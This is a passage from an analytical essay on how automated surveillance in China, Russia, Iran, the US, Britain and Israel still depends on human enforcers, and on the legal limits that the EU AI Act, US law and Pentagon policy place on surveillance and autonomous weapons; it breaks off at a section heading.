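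Xinjiang, in the far west of China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In 2017, after ethnic riots and a series of attacks by Uyghur militants, the authorities began mass detentions there. Credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to a million.

The police found many of these people through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' reports. A Berlin security company took apart a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else, used more electricity than normal, or left their home area without permission. The app also listed 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Much of this seems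 to have worked by simple rules. For example, if a driver was not the car's registered owner, an officer was supposed to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have been more sophisticated.

After flagging someone, the platform sent an official to question that person or the family and enter the answers. Officials also supplied much of the original data, including people's blood types and the colour of their cars. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit homes regularly, and from 2016 they made officials stay in Muslim families' homes. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from working so hard to keep up with the work the platform assigned.

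A leaked party document, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that the platform sent local governments in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome by the end of the week | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
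| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin criticises officials for checking names carelessly. Some people on the list had moved away, some had died, and others were using borrowed identity papers or phones registered under false names. It proposed using more labour, with police and neighbourhood groups going from house to house. The bulletin expresses no concern that the platform might be flagging harmless people. The calibration dilemma arises only if a ruler wants to avoid punishing the innocent, or at least fears the consequences, and Xinjiang's leaders apparently preferred to lock up almost anyone they had doubts about. They therefore did not have to tell false positives from real threats, but they needed camps and guards for hundreds of thousands of people.

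China Brief's *Chen Quanguo* (2017) counted 90,866 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year after Chen became its party secretary, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009. About 95% were for assistant police, most of them linked to some 7,500 small police stations on street corners. In a sample of recruitment rounds, the authorities filled 86% of assistant posts in 2016 but only 63% in 2017, when they were offering about 4,700 yuan a month, about 50% more than a typical job in a small private business paid. The government feared the Uyghurs, and many of the recruits it paid to watch them were themselves poor Uyghurs with little schooling.

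The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* gives a conservative estimate of 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people in Xinjiang in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. That is about 110,000 staff for a population of about 23 million. Adding the 200,000 home visitors gives about 13,000 watchers per million inhabitants, not far below the Stasi's 17,000. If they mainly watched the 13 million Turkic Muslims, the figure is about 24,000 per million. The comparison is rough, because the home visitors probably did not all serve at once, and the Stasi figure leaves out East Germany's ordinary police. Even so, one of the most heavily automated surveillance systems of its day employed about as many people to watch its targets as the Stasi did.

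The machines did help the authorities control those employees. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and logged officers' locations when they submitted information. Gunitsky and Schneier raised a similar possibility, that software could make refusal more dangerous for enforcers without replacing them.

Some officials refused to go along with mass detention. Ramzy and Buckley (2019), in *'Absolutely No Mercy'*, used leaked party papers to describe Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand, a county of 900,000 people. Wang at first followed orders. He built two large detention centres, put 20,000 people in them, and more than doubled spending on checkpoints, surveillance and other security to about $180 million in 2017, or $200 per resident. Then he quietly released more than 7,000 inmates. In a confession he may have signed under duress, he wrote that the detentions would deepen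 resentment and that they made it impossible to meet the economic targets on which his promotion depended.

Wang lost his post and went on trial, and officials across Xinjiang had to listen to his confession. In 2017 the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members there for failings in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as the year before. Chen also brought in hundreds of officials from the north to help enforce the campaign in the south. By refusing, one well-placed man freed thousands of people for a time, but the party had enough other officials to replace him. According to Ramzy and Buckley, teams of human investigators travelled the region looking for officials who were not doing enough, so the party did not rely on the app to find them.

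Policing in Xinjiang later became less visible. The surveillance researcher Darren Byler told Li (2025), in *Xi celebrates in Xinjiang amid surveillance and repression*, that there were fewer intrusive checkpoints, while systems that recognise faces and number plates were still running. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a 2026 article in Foreign Policy, suggests that much of the work continued out of sight, so the change may not show that a government can keep control with fewer people once a large force has subdued a population. The article relies mainly on Zhang Yabo, a former village policeman who fled China in late 2023. Zhang says that local officials received quotas for short detentions that year and searched through a decade of residents' lives for offences, such as missing a flag-raising ceremony. He also says that during the mass detentions county officials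 hid the true numbers from their superiors because they feared a high figure would make their county look unstable. If he is right, the leadership lacked reliable information about its own camps despite the extensive surveillance.

### Health codes and the blank-paper protests

Turning someone's health code red takes far less labour than sending him to a camp. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan were travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to complain. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives the findings of the official investigation. Two city officials decided to stop the depositors, and three other people, including a manager at the city's data company, carried out the decision by turning 1,317 people's codes red.

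The five therefore restricted about 260 people each on average. Any of the three who carried out the order could have objected, but apparently none did. They never had to face the depositors, and the guards who enforced the codes could not know that a red code was false. A soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd knows what he is doing, but a guard at a railway station who turns away a man with a red code may believe he is preventing an epidemic. Software can thus deprive enforcers of the chance to refuse, because it can keep them from seeing what they are enforcing.

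The red codes did not work for long. Sixth Tone reported that only 446 of the 1,317 depositors were in Zhengzhou, so the codes had also turned red for hundreds of people elsewhere, and their complaints spread online. The party punished the five officials, but some depositors kept getting red codes. On 10 July hundreds of people protested outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away. The next day the authorities announced that they would start to repay the smaller depositors, so the government ended up using both force and money, as it might have done without any software.

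A much larger failure came in November, when China's millions of cameras and almost three years of tracking its citizens' movements did not stop crowds from gathering to protest. A fire in a block of flats had killed ten people in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that thousands protested in cities including Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and Wuhan. They held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

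The technology was more useful to the police after the protests. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who took more than 20 calls from protesters and from friends and relatives of people in detention, told AFP that police in several cities seemed to have used camera footage and face recognition (Channels TV, 2022). She thought police in Beijing might have used phone locations, or the health codes that passengers scanned when they took taxis to the protests. She also said that police contacted many people who had merely walked past. She did not know exactly how the police had found them, and nobody outside the police seems to know.

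Being surveilled was a new experience for people who had never been in trouble. An article in Deccan Herald explains that surveillance had felt remote to many Chinese people because the police more often used it against dissidents, ethnic minorities and migrant workers.

The government gave in on the lockdowns but also arrested some of the protesters who had forced it to. Crowds can still win concessions under surveillance, but each participant runs a greater risk because he can be identified after he leaves the street. That should make a second protest harder to start than the first. Surveillance also helps a ruler who doubts his troops, since he can let a crowd go home and later send a few police to each participant's address.

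### The Moscow metro

Moscow's police have used cameras against people who protested alone. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of the imprisoned activist Konstantin Kotov holding a banner. Police found pictures of him on social media, identified him, and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration involving a "quickly assembled object".

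Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia never admitted using face recognition to find him, and he had no document to prove it because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The judges inferred it from how quickly the police identified him and from the government's failure to deny it. They held that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law, but they did not ban the technology.

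The ruling had little effect in Moscow. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and the court could hear the case only because the events took place before then. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that the judgment still sets a precedent for the countries that remain in the convention, so the Russian protester's case may protect commuters in cities such as Paris more than those in Moscow.

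The political police came to use the metro's system, Sfera, routinely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that the city had presented Sfera as a modern way to pay fares, and that the system draws on passport records and other government databases. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people in connection with protests. Many Muscovites who had demonstrated in the past said that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest was under way. A 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions.

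A metro arrest requires very few people. The software picks one passenger out of millions, and a couple of officers wait for him on the platform. They would lose their jobs if they refused, and all they have to do is take a quiet commuter to a police station for a few hours. They may not know why he is on the watchlist.

There are few such arrests, though. Human rights monitors counted more than 19,000 detentions for anti-war protest across Russia in 2022, and riot police made nearly all of them on the spot. The 141 is surely an undercount, since the police need not say how they found someone, but the true number would have to be many times higher for cameras to account for most of the repression. Cameras may be most useful to the government for preventive repression, by stopping experienced protesters on the few days that matter.

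### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

Iran used cameras to try to make millions of women cover their hair in public. Mass protests broke out in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf, died in custody. Patrols that seized women in the street had become dangerous for the government, so in April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to enforce the dress code instead. When a camera recorded an unveiled woman in a car, the car's owner received a warning by text message, and after repeated offences the police could impound the car. Approved volunteers could also report a number plate through a phone app called Nazer.

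This reduced the number of confrontations, but it still needed officers to impound the cars and shopkeepers to turn away unveiled customers. Many women ignored the messages. In December 2024 the government shelved a harsher dress law that parliament had passed, and by then unveiled women were a common sight in Tehran. Fines work when few people break a rule, but once very many do, the police cannot impound every car, and each woman who goes unpunished encourages others.

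At the end of December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of the currency. Within two weeks the protests had reached all 31 provinces, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls them the largest since the 1979 revolution. On 8 January the government cut off the internet. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*, summarising a Guardian report, says that Chinese technology helped the government isolate Iran's 93 million people from the global network. The shutdown probably helped the government more than surveillance cameras did, because it made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for the outside world to see what followed. Security forces then fired live ammunition at the crowds, and foreign Shia militias took part.

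Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of ten. The government put the total at 3,117, including members of the security forces. Even that is more than three times the official Egyptian count for 2011. By February the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that verifies deaths individually, had confirmed about 7,000 and was still examining thousands of other reports. Time magazine cited two senior officials at Iran's health ministry who thought that as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone, close to the total that Anastasopoulos and Lian give. Verified counts are likely to be too low when the internet is down and families are afraid to speak, while the higher figures come from sources outsiders cannot check.

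The Iranian government's reliance on gunmen is strong evidence that current surveillance has not freed rulers from needing human enforcers. It is much weaker evidence about future machines, because the enforcers in Iran obeyed. No large unit is known to have changed sides, as the helicopter crews did in Manila. A government whose men will kill thousands of people in two days has less need of armed robots than one whose men might hesitate. The use of foreign militias suggests that Iran's leaders had some doubts about their own men, since fighters from abroad, as in Bahrain, have fewer relatives in the crowd. If so, the leaders were using foreigners to get the reliability that a drone fleet might provide.

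### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Outsiders can see more of how such systems work in the United States, because lawsuits force officials to explain themselves. Since 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have carried an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches some 200 million government images to find the person's name and immigration status. An internal Department of Homeland Security document says that people may not decline a scan and that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. According to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed in January 2026, federal agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

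Face recognition works less well on a struggling person than on a passport photograph. In a court case in Oregon, an immigration official testified that agents had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names. A person is supposed to catch such mistakes, but an agent who has already handcuffed someone has some reason to believe whichever result justifies the arrest.

The agency was hiring enforcers at the same time. In January 2026 it announced that it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in less than a year. As in Xinjiang, a government that wanted many more arrests both bought software and hired people. Software alone would have given it longer lists of people to arrest but no more officers to make the arrests.

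Government departments also hold data that other departments want, and some officials have refused to hand it over. In April 2025 the acting head of the Internal Revenue Service, Melanie Krause, decided to resign after the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials. Her resignation did little to hinder the government, just as Xu Qinxian's refusal had done little to hinder Deng. The sharing went ahead, and ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge found the sharing unlawful and stopped it.

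Federal agencies can avoid some of these obstacles by buying data. Phone apps collect people's locations, brokers sell them, and the agencies argue that they need no warrant for data anyone can buy. Federal agencies can also borrow data from local police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how informal sharing lets federal agents get around state laws that restrict the use of plate readers. Officers are supposed to enter a reason for each search, but many write something so vague that an audit reveals nothing. Some search for private purposes. Prosecutors accuse a former deputy in Florida of looking up his wife more than 100 times, according to the Crow's Nest news digest *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026). Several towns have cancelled their contracts for plate readers.

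In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball imagines a government combining these tools. The government links anonymous social media accounts to real names through purchased data, sends AI-run personas into protesters' private chat groups, and has cameras ready to recognise the organisers when they arrive. The scenario is invented, but Ball argues that all the technology exists. He recalls that, a little over a decade ago, the National Security Agency had spent billions of dollars on bulk collection, and the only result it could point to was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to a terrorist group. The agency had far more data than its analysts could read, and language models remove much of that problem.

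Ball's claim that such a system would make peaceful protest of the kind seen in Minneapolis impossible seems too strong. In the winter of 2025 to 2026 the government sent about 3,000 immigration agents to the area, and thousands of residents followed them, filmed them and blew whistles to warn their neighbours. Many did so openly, near their own homes. One of them, Nicole Cleland, said in a sworn statement that an agent had called her by name and told her he had face recognition. Three days after the encounter, the government withdrew her membership of a scheme that speeds travellers through airports. It gave no clear reason, so the connection is unproven, but the government can impose penalties of this sort without an arrest or trial.

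The residents kept coming, even after federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. In February 2026 the administration announced that it was ending the operation. People fear being identified when they expect punishment to follow, and American courts, newspapers and elections still limited what the government could do to people it identified. Without those limits, the same tools would be far more intimidating.

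### Live facial recognition in Britain

In Britain the police use live facial recognition almost entirely to stop people on watchlists of suspects, offenders under court orders and missing people. London's cameras led to a substantial number of arrests, 1,500 between January and mid-October 2026, or about one for every 3,000 faces scanned. In AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, defended a plan to use the cameras more, arguing that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals. His force points to wanted rapists and robbers whom it might not otherwise have found.

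Critics object that the police check the identities of millions of innocent people, who would resent the same check if an officer carried it out in person. They also object to errors, which have mostly affected black people. In February 2024, outside London Bridge station, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a black man who worked to keep young people away from knife crime. The cameras had misidentified him, and officers held him for about half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification.

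Police rely mainly on their general common-law powers to prevent crime when they use live facial recognition. They must also comply with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces then wrote more detailed policies, and the Metropolitan Police later defeated a challenge that Thompson had helped to bring against its policy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* counts 13 forces with camera vans and reports that operators still have wide discretion and that procedures vary from one deployment to the next.

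Live facial recognition in Britain has not made the government any less dependent on consent, and its results are those of ordinary policing. Police officers choose the site, compile the watchlist, check each alert and decide whether to arrest, and prosecutors and courts then handle the case. Any of these people could object to a politically motivated arrest.

A future government that wanted to use this equipment as Moscow does would have to change very little of it. Someone would have to add the names of protest organisers to a list. Compiling that list would take far fewer people than searching a crowd for the organisers, and officers on the street would see only another alert. Whether this could happen depends on who controls the list and who can inspect it.

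### Approval in Hong Kong and Gaza

Hong Kong's police have chosen to oversee their own face recognition searches. In November 2026 they announced that they would add face recognition to their camera network, which they plan to expand to 60,000 cameras by 2028. According to Crow's Nest, a search will need an inspector's approval, and the police will keep data for up to 180 days. An inspector is a fairly junior officer whose career depends on his superiors, so this rule may stop a constable from looking up a former girlfriend but is unlikely to stop a search that the government wants. In 2019 the city's protesters hid from cameras behind masks and umbrellas and dazzled them with laser pointers, but with a network of this size they would also have to hide on the way home.

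An organisation in a hurry may also not give people enough time to review what they approve. During the war in Gaza the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to recommend people as military targets, with an identification error of about 10%. The army says that analysts checked that each target met the legal criteria. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites investigative reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name because they had to meet performance standards, and mainly checked that the target was a man. At that rate one analyst could approve 180 targets an hour. The analyst could in principle refuse any of them, but would know almost nothing about the person targeted.

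### How these cases came to light

Most of what outsiders know about Xinjiang's platform comes from a copied app, some leaked files and a few people who escaped. The app dates from November 2017, and the bulletin covers one week. *From Democracies to Autocracies* chose its six systems partly because enough information about them was available in English, so the sample leaves out more secretive governments. Zhang's account of county officials who hid their detention figures is a reason to doubt the numbers in official documents, even those the party never meant to publish.

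Failures of surveillance also attract more attention than successes. Reporters around the world covered the protests in Shanghai and Tehran, but they rarely hear about a march that the police prevented by visiting its organiser the night before. A collection of famous cases will therefore make preventive repression look less effective than it is.

Even a well-documented case rarely shows which measure had the effect. Xinjiang had no major attack in the two years before China Brief's article appeared, but over roughly the same period it acquired cameras, camps, checkpoints and tens of thousands of new police. Any one of these might have been enough to prevent attacks, and attacks might have become rarer without them. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Iran is a counterexample to the claim that a government with face-recognition cameras can always prevent an uprising, and Henan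 to the claim that software always needs a large staff to restrict many people's movements.

It is harder to find out whether the need for staff falls over time, because this requires figures for the same place over many years. Xinjiang would be the best place to look. If its government has dismissed most of the assistant police it hired in 2017 and kept the same control with cameras, that would be the clearest evidence yet that machines can replace enforcers. The job advertisements that revealed the hiring could help, but they show only whom the police want to recruit, so researchers would also need to find out how many have left.

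## Legal limits on surveillance and automated force

British police could add protest organisers to a face-recognition watchlist without buying new cameras, so the main obstacle is the law. Laws of this kind differ in what they forbid and who can lift them, and governments have already wanted to get round several of them.

### Live face recognition in the European Union

The European Union has a much stricter rule than Britain. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has forbidden "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who put mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. London's police use live facial recognition in much the same way about once a day.

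The European Parliament at first supported a complete ban, as Biometric Update reported, but the final law has three exceptions. Police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a serious crime that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

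No exception applies automatically. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each country must first pass a law choosing which exceptions it wants, and a judge or independent authority must then approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A minister therefore cannot lift the ban alone, and a national parliament can choose only from the three existing exceptions.

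The ban covers only live identification. The law firm Freshfields explains that identification generally falls outside the ban if the person has probably left the place before the software processes the image. It then counts as "high-risk", and police may do it under looser conditions. The subtitle of Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), which asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing", seems too dismissive, since live identification lets police pick one passenger off a metro platform. But Chinese police seem to have traced many of the blank-paper protesters after they had gone home, and a ban like Europe's would not have stopped that.

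The ban also does not cover developing or selling live systems, because the exceptions allow some uses of them. A police force can therefore own all the equipment, and the law limits only when the force may use it.

Article 2 of the Act also exempts any system that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever agency runs it. A domestic intelligence service could therefore use systems that the Act bars the police from using. In cases about phone records, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But those cases concerned orders to private phone companies, and the court might treat state-run systems differently.

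The ban on live identification has not changed, but the start date for the rules on delayed identification has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new date in May 2026.

Hungary tested the ban almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament gave the police grounds to ban Pride marches and let them use face recognition to identify anyone who attended despite a ban. Attending carried a fine of up to about €500, far below the four-year prison threshold, so live identification would have broken EU law. The Commission said it was studying the Hungarian law but took no legal action before the Budapest march on 28 June. At least 100,000 people came, several times the usual number. The police later announced that they would not fine the marchers, apparently more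 because of the size of the crowd than because of Article 5.

### The Fourth Amendment and data for sale

The United States has no federal law like Article 5. Its main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant from a judge. For decades courts held that it did not protect records a person had handed to a company, such as bank statements or the numbers dialled from a phone.

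The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The records contained nearly 12,900 location points, about 100 a day. The court held, by five votes to four, that the police need a warrant for a week or more of such records. It drew on an earlier case about a tracking device on a car, in which Justice Samuel Alito had observed that the greatest protections of privacy used to be "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one car for a month took a team of officers, so the police seldom did it. *Carpenter* partly replaces that lost practical limit with a legal rule.

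The rule in *Carpenter* is narrow. The majority said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras, and lower courts have had to decide when many cameras amount to more than an ordinary tool. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* to rule against the use of aircraft to film most of Baltimore in daylight. But in January 2026 a federal judge upheld the network of roughly 175 number-plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia.

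The amendment also does little for people whom the police watch but never charge, because its usual remedy is to keep evidence out of a trial. Even after Carpenter's victory, an appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

Federal agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies when they compel a company to hand over data but not when they pay for it. In March 2026 the director of the FBI, Kash Patel, confirmed to senators that the bureau buys data that can be used to track people. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid agencies to buy data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Members of both parties included a similar ban in a wider surveillance bill in 2026. Montana restricted such purchases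 by its own state and local agencies in 2025, but its law does not cover federal agencies.

### Soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress allows it. Prosecutors have almost never brought a case under it. It does not cover the National Guard while state governors command it. Its largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send in troops against a rebellion or when he judges that the ordinary courts cannot enforce federal law. George H. W. Bush used that power during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. The president, whom the Posse Comitatus Act most needs to restrain, can therefore largely lift its restrictions himself.

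The Posse Comitatus Act has still had some effect, and the courts, though slow, have made domestic military deployments harder to repeat. In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 marines to Los Angeles. On 2 September a federal judge found that the government had broken the Act by using them for tasks such as blocking traffic and controlling crowds. By then only about 300 of the troops remained, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In December the Supreme Court refused to let the president deploy the Guard in Chicago for the time being. Its decision concerned a different statute but depended partly on when the military may lawfully enforce the law. About a week later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

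The Act restricts who enforces the law but not what equipment they use. During the same protests in Los Angeles, Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over the city. The military developed the Predator, but the agency is civilian, so the Act did not apply. A government that wanted to use armed machines at home could similarly avoid the Act by giving them to a police or immigration agency.

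### Number-plate cameras and local votes

Most American surveillance equipment belongs to towns and counties, whose voters can get rid of it. License-plate cameras are the best test of that power, because many places had to decide in 2026 whether to keep them.

The largest supplier is Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta. Its cameras photograph every vehicle that passes, and software reads the plate and identifies features such as the make, colour and bumper stickers. Towns typically keep the records for 30 days. An officer can search his own town's cameras and those of every agency that shares its data with his. Stieber (2026) reports in *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* that the cameras are in 49 states, and the security blog breached.company puts the total at around 120,000.

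Flock has advertised more than 20 billion plate readings a month. The United States has about 290 million vehicles, so each is read roughly twice a day on average, compared with the 100 daily location points in Carpenter's phone records. This difference helps explain why a judge might treat plate readers more leniently, but it shrinks as more cameras are installed.

Police have misused the system for private and political ends. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony charges over Flock data, and that eight officers misused the system in DeKalb County, Georgia. Crow's Nest notes that Florida prosecutors dropped charges against a deputy over 381 unauthorised searches. The political cases are more serious for the question of consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights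 group, examined search logs from late 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

The cameras also make mistakes. An inspector general found that in two months the Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

Police have good arguments for keeping plate readers. Criminals drive across town boundaries, so a camera is far more useful as part of a network. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, a witness described a car, and Providence police used Flock's cameras to help trace it. Officials in Tempe, Arizona, said the cameras had helped their police even as they ended the contract. Police also point out that anyone on the pavement can read a number plate, and that every search leaves a log. The logs helped expose the officers who spied on people they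 knew, but they are less useful against political searches because an officer can enter a vague reason.

Councils often turned against the system because of data sharing. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report that Santa Cruz and several other Californian cities had discovered their data in Flock's national network, although officials had not intended to share it and state law restricts such sharing. Mountain View's council voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract over unauthorised access, according to *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026). Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras in November.

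Smalley cites a count by the non-profit Secure Justice showing that more than 90 cities and counties ended contracts with Flock in August 2026, out of a little over 200 since 2021. Flock told TechSpot (2026) that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals this year by about ten to one. Secure Justice had by then counted 165 cancellations for the year, so Flock's ratio would imply some 1,650 new cities in eight months, about a third of the 5,000 communities it serves. Flock probably defined a loss much more narrowly. Even so, the 200 or so cancellations since 2021 are few compared with its 5,000 customers.

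Two Republican governors also restricted plate readers. Florida barred them from state highways on 31 August, days after Ron DeSantis attacked the idea of "a digital AI surveillance state". In Texas, Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had secretly spent $30 million, raised by a tax on car insurance, on a network of them. Nobody had asked for a local vote on that network.

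Cancelling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Tempe switched off all 33 of its plate readers and decided not to replace them, as Centers (2026) describes in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. Denver, however, gave a plate-reader contract to another company, Axon, after dropping Flock. Los Angeles announced that it would not renew its contract but was renegotiating within a week, Fortune (2026) reported. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, officials disclosed that cameras had kept recording drivers while covered with bags.

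A town's vote also covers only its own streets. Tempe's 33 cameras were about 0.03% of the national total, and its residents pass other cameras as soon as they drive to the next town. One town's refusal hardly affects a federal agency searching the network, but refusals by several hundred towns would leave real gaps in coverage, much as in the crackdown with 100 squads. This check exists only because thousands of councils hold the contracts. If a federal agency owned the cameras, Tempe's council could object to them but not remove them.

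Who owns surveillance systems also matters within a single town. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees police in the California city, warned that pending proposals would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single platform run by Flock. A council can refuse a drone fairly easily, but leaving a company that all its police systems depend on will be harder.

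### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon wrote most of the American rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, allows such weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and a similar trio must approve them again before troops receive them.

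Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that attack only targets an operator has chosen and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so it does not limit surveillance.

Nobody has defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. The article also describes Anduril's Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In practice, an operator has had to approve each attack. The operator can refuse because of procedure, not because the drone needs approval to work, so an army could remove that check without building a new machine.

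CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people read the directive too narrowly, as a rule about drones and missiles, when the software that assigns their targets may make the real decision. This software would be more useful than the weapons themselves to a ruler with too few loyal enforcers, because it could direct thousands of machines that each still met the rules.

The directive is policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to use waivers sparingly and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected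 that a hasty revision might shorten testing or reduce operators' judgment, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent this. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, finished in committee in June, that would write the review process into law, making it harder to change. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. Such records could matter a great deal after an unlawful attack. But the draft gives less specific protection against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While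 Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises a government audit that found the Pentagon's AI oversight office already 70% understaffed.

The directive's policy section does not distinguish between operations abroad and at home. It would presumably govern only the design and approval of an army drone used over Chicago. The Posse Comitatus Act and its exceptions determine whether the army may police the city at all. The directive does not apply to a city police department or to ICE, because neither belongs to the Defense Department.

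### One command for the drones

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan on 30 September 2026 to combine the Pentagon's drone programmes in an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The team preparing it is called Project Agincourt, after the battle that opens Major Craycraft's essay on citizenship and the mass army. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

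Creating such a command requires an act of Congress, an important limit because it applies before the force exists. But under the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Funding plans are also moving faster than legislation. The Pentagon set up a smaller group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, 240 times as much.

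The command has an ordinary military purpose, and Vincent doesn't describe anything in the plan about domestic use. But it would give fewer people control over many of the machines, and someone planning to seize power would find one headquarters easier to win over than several rival services.

### Rules for war and rules for home

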